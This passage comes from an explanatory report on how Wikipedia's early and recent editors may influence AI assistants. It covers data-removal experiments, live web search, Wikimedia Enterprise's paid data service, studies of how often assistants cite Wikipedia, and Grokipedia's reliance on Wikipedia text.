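| Without Wikipedia | 0.04 | 0.57 |
| Difference | 0.06 | 0.03 |

In this example, post-training causes most of the lean, but half of Wikipedia's small effect remains afterward. A researcher who tested only the models trained with Wikipedia would see the score rise from 0.10 to 0.60 and miss Wikipedia's effect. The test should include open-ended questions as well as forced choices, since base models handle forced choices badly.

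*Alignment Pretraining* roughly followed this plan for text about AI, and Waight and colleagues did something similar with Chinese news. Nobody seems to have done it for Wikipedia. Removing all of Wikipedia also wouldn't isolate the early editors' influence. That would require the more selective removal described in the previous section.

### Reading Wikipedia while answering

An assistant that searches the web can use the current version of a Wikipedia article, however old its training data is. Later edits can therefore reach users without retraining, including edits that introduce mistakes, vandalism or slant.

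Drawing on the live article favours recent editors over early ones. A sentence written in 2002 and deleted in 2010 can't reach a user through the live article, but early wording that has survived can, and so can an early decision about how to organise the article.

Web search also complicates any test of the claim. An assistant that repeats a phrase from Wikipedia may have learned it in training or just read it in a search result. Researchers who want to measure the effect of training should switch off web search.

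The Wikimedia Foundation sells access to Wikipedia data through a paid service, Wikimedia Enterprise. The service supplies copies of whole language editions, which suit training, as well as the latest version of individual articles and a stream of changes, which suit assistants that need current information. In January 2026 the Foundation announced that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity were among the service's customers. It did not say in the announcement how much Wikipedia text any of these companies puts into a training corpus, or how often the company repeats that text.

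Assistants cite Wikipedia often. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) compared the sources used by a GPT model with web search, Google's AI Overviews (the AI-written summaries above some search results) and ordinary Google results:

| System | Queries for which Wikipedia appeared |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Google results | 81% |
| GPT with web search | 49% |
| Google's AI Overviews | 28% |

Wikipedia was the most common source in all three. The GPT model cited it far more often than *Encyclopædia Britannica* (9 percent) or Reuters (5 percent). The rate for Wikipedia ranged from 35 percent for business to 74 percent for music, so a different set of questions would give a different average.

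The table may understate Wikipedia's importance to the GPT model relative to ordinary Google, because Google shows nine or ten links for each query and the GPT model typically cites three. If no query produced more than one Wikipedia link, Wikipedia would make up about 16 percent of the GPT model's citations and about 9 percent of Google's results. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) also found Wikipedia among the most cited sources for most of the four assistants it tested.

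Citations may understate how much an assistant reads. According to *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), ChatGPT cited 13 percent of the pages its searches returned in real conversations, Claude 20 percent, and DeepSeek 34 percent. Some of the other pages were presumably irrelevant, but an assistant could adopt a Wikipedia article's framing and cite the newspaper that the article relied on.

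### Grokipedia

An assistant can also find Wikipedia's wording in a rival encyclopedia. Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia in October 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia, which Musk considers politically biased. xAI's language model Grok writes and revises the articles (*Epistemic Substitution*, 2025). Readers can suggest corrections but can't edit the text.

Grokipedia was supposed to replace Wikipedia's editors, but it still relies heavily on their work. *What did Elon change?* (2025) found that 56 percent of Grokipedia's articles carried a notice that they were adapted from Wikipedia, yet only about one in 100,000 of its citations pointed to Wikipedia or another Wikimedia site. An assistant that cites Grokipedia may therefore repeat a Wikipedia editor's sentence without linking to the page where the sentence's history is public.

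A Grokipedia article copied from Wikipedia can keep a slanted sentence that Wikipedia's editors have since removed. Grok can also rewrite the sentence or add a slant of its own. *Epistemic Substitution* reports that newer versions of Grokipedia appear to depend less directly on Wikipedia's text, so the influence that Wikipedia's editors have on an assistant's answers through Grokipedia is probably shrinking.
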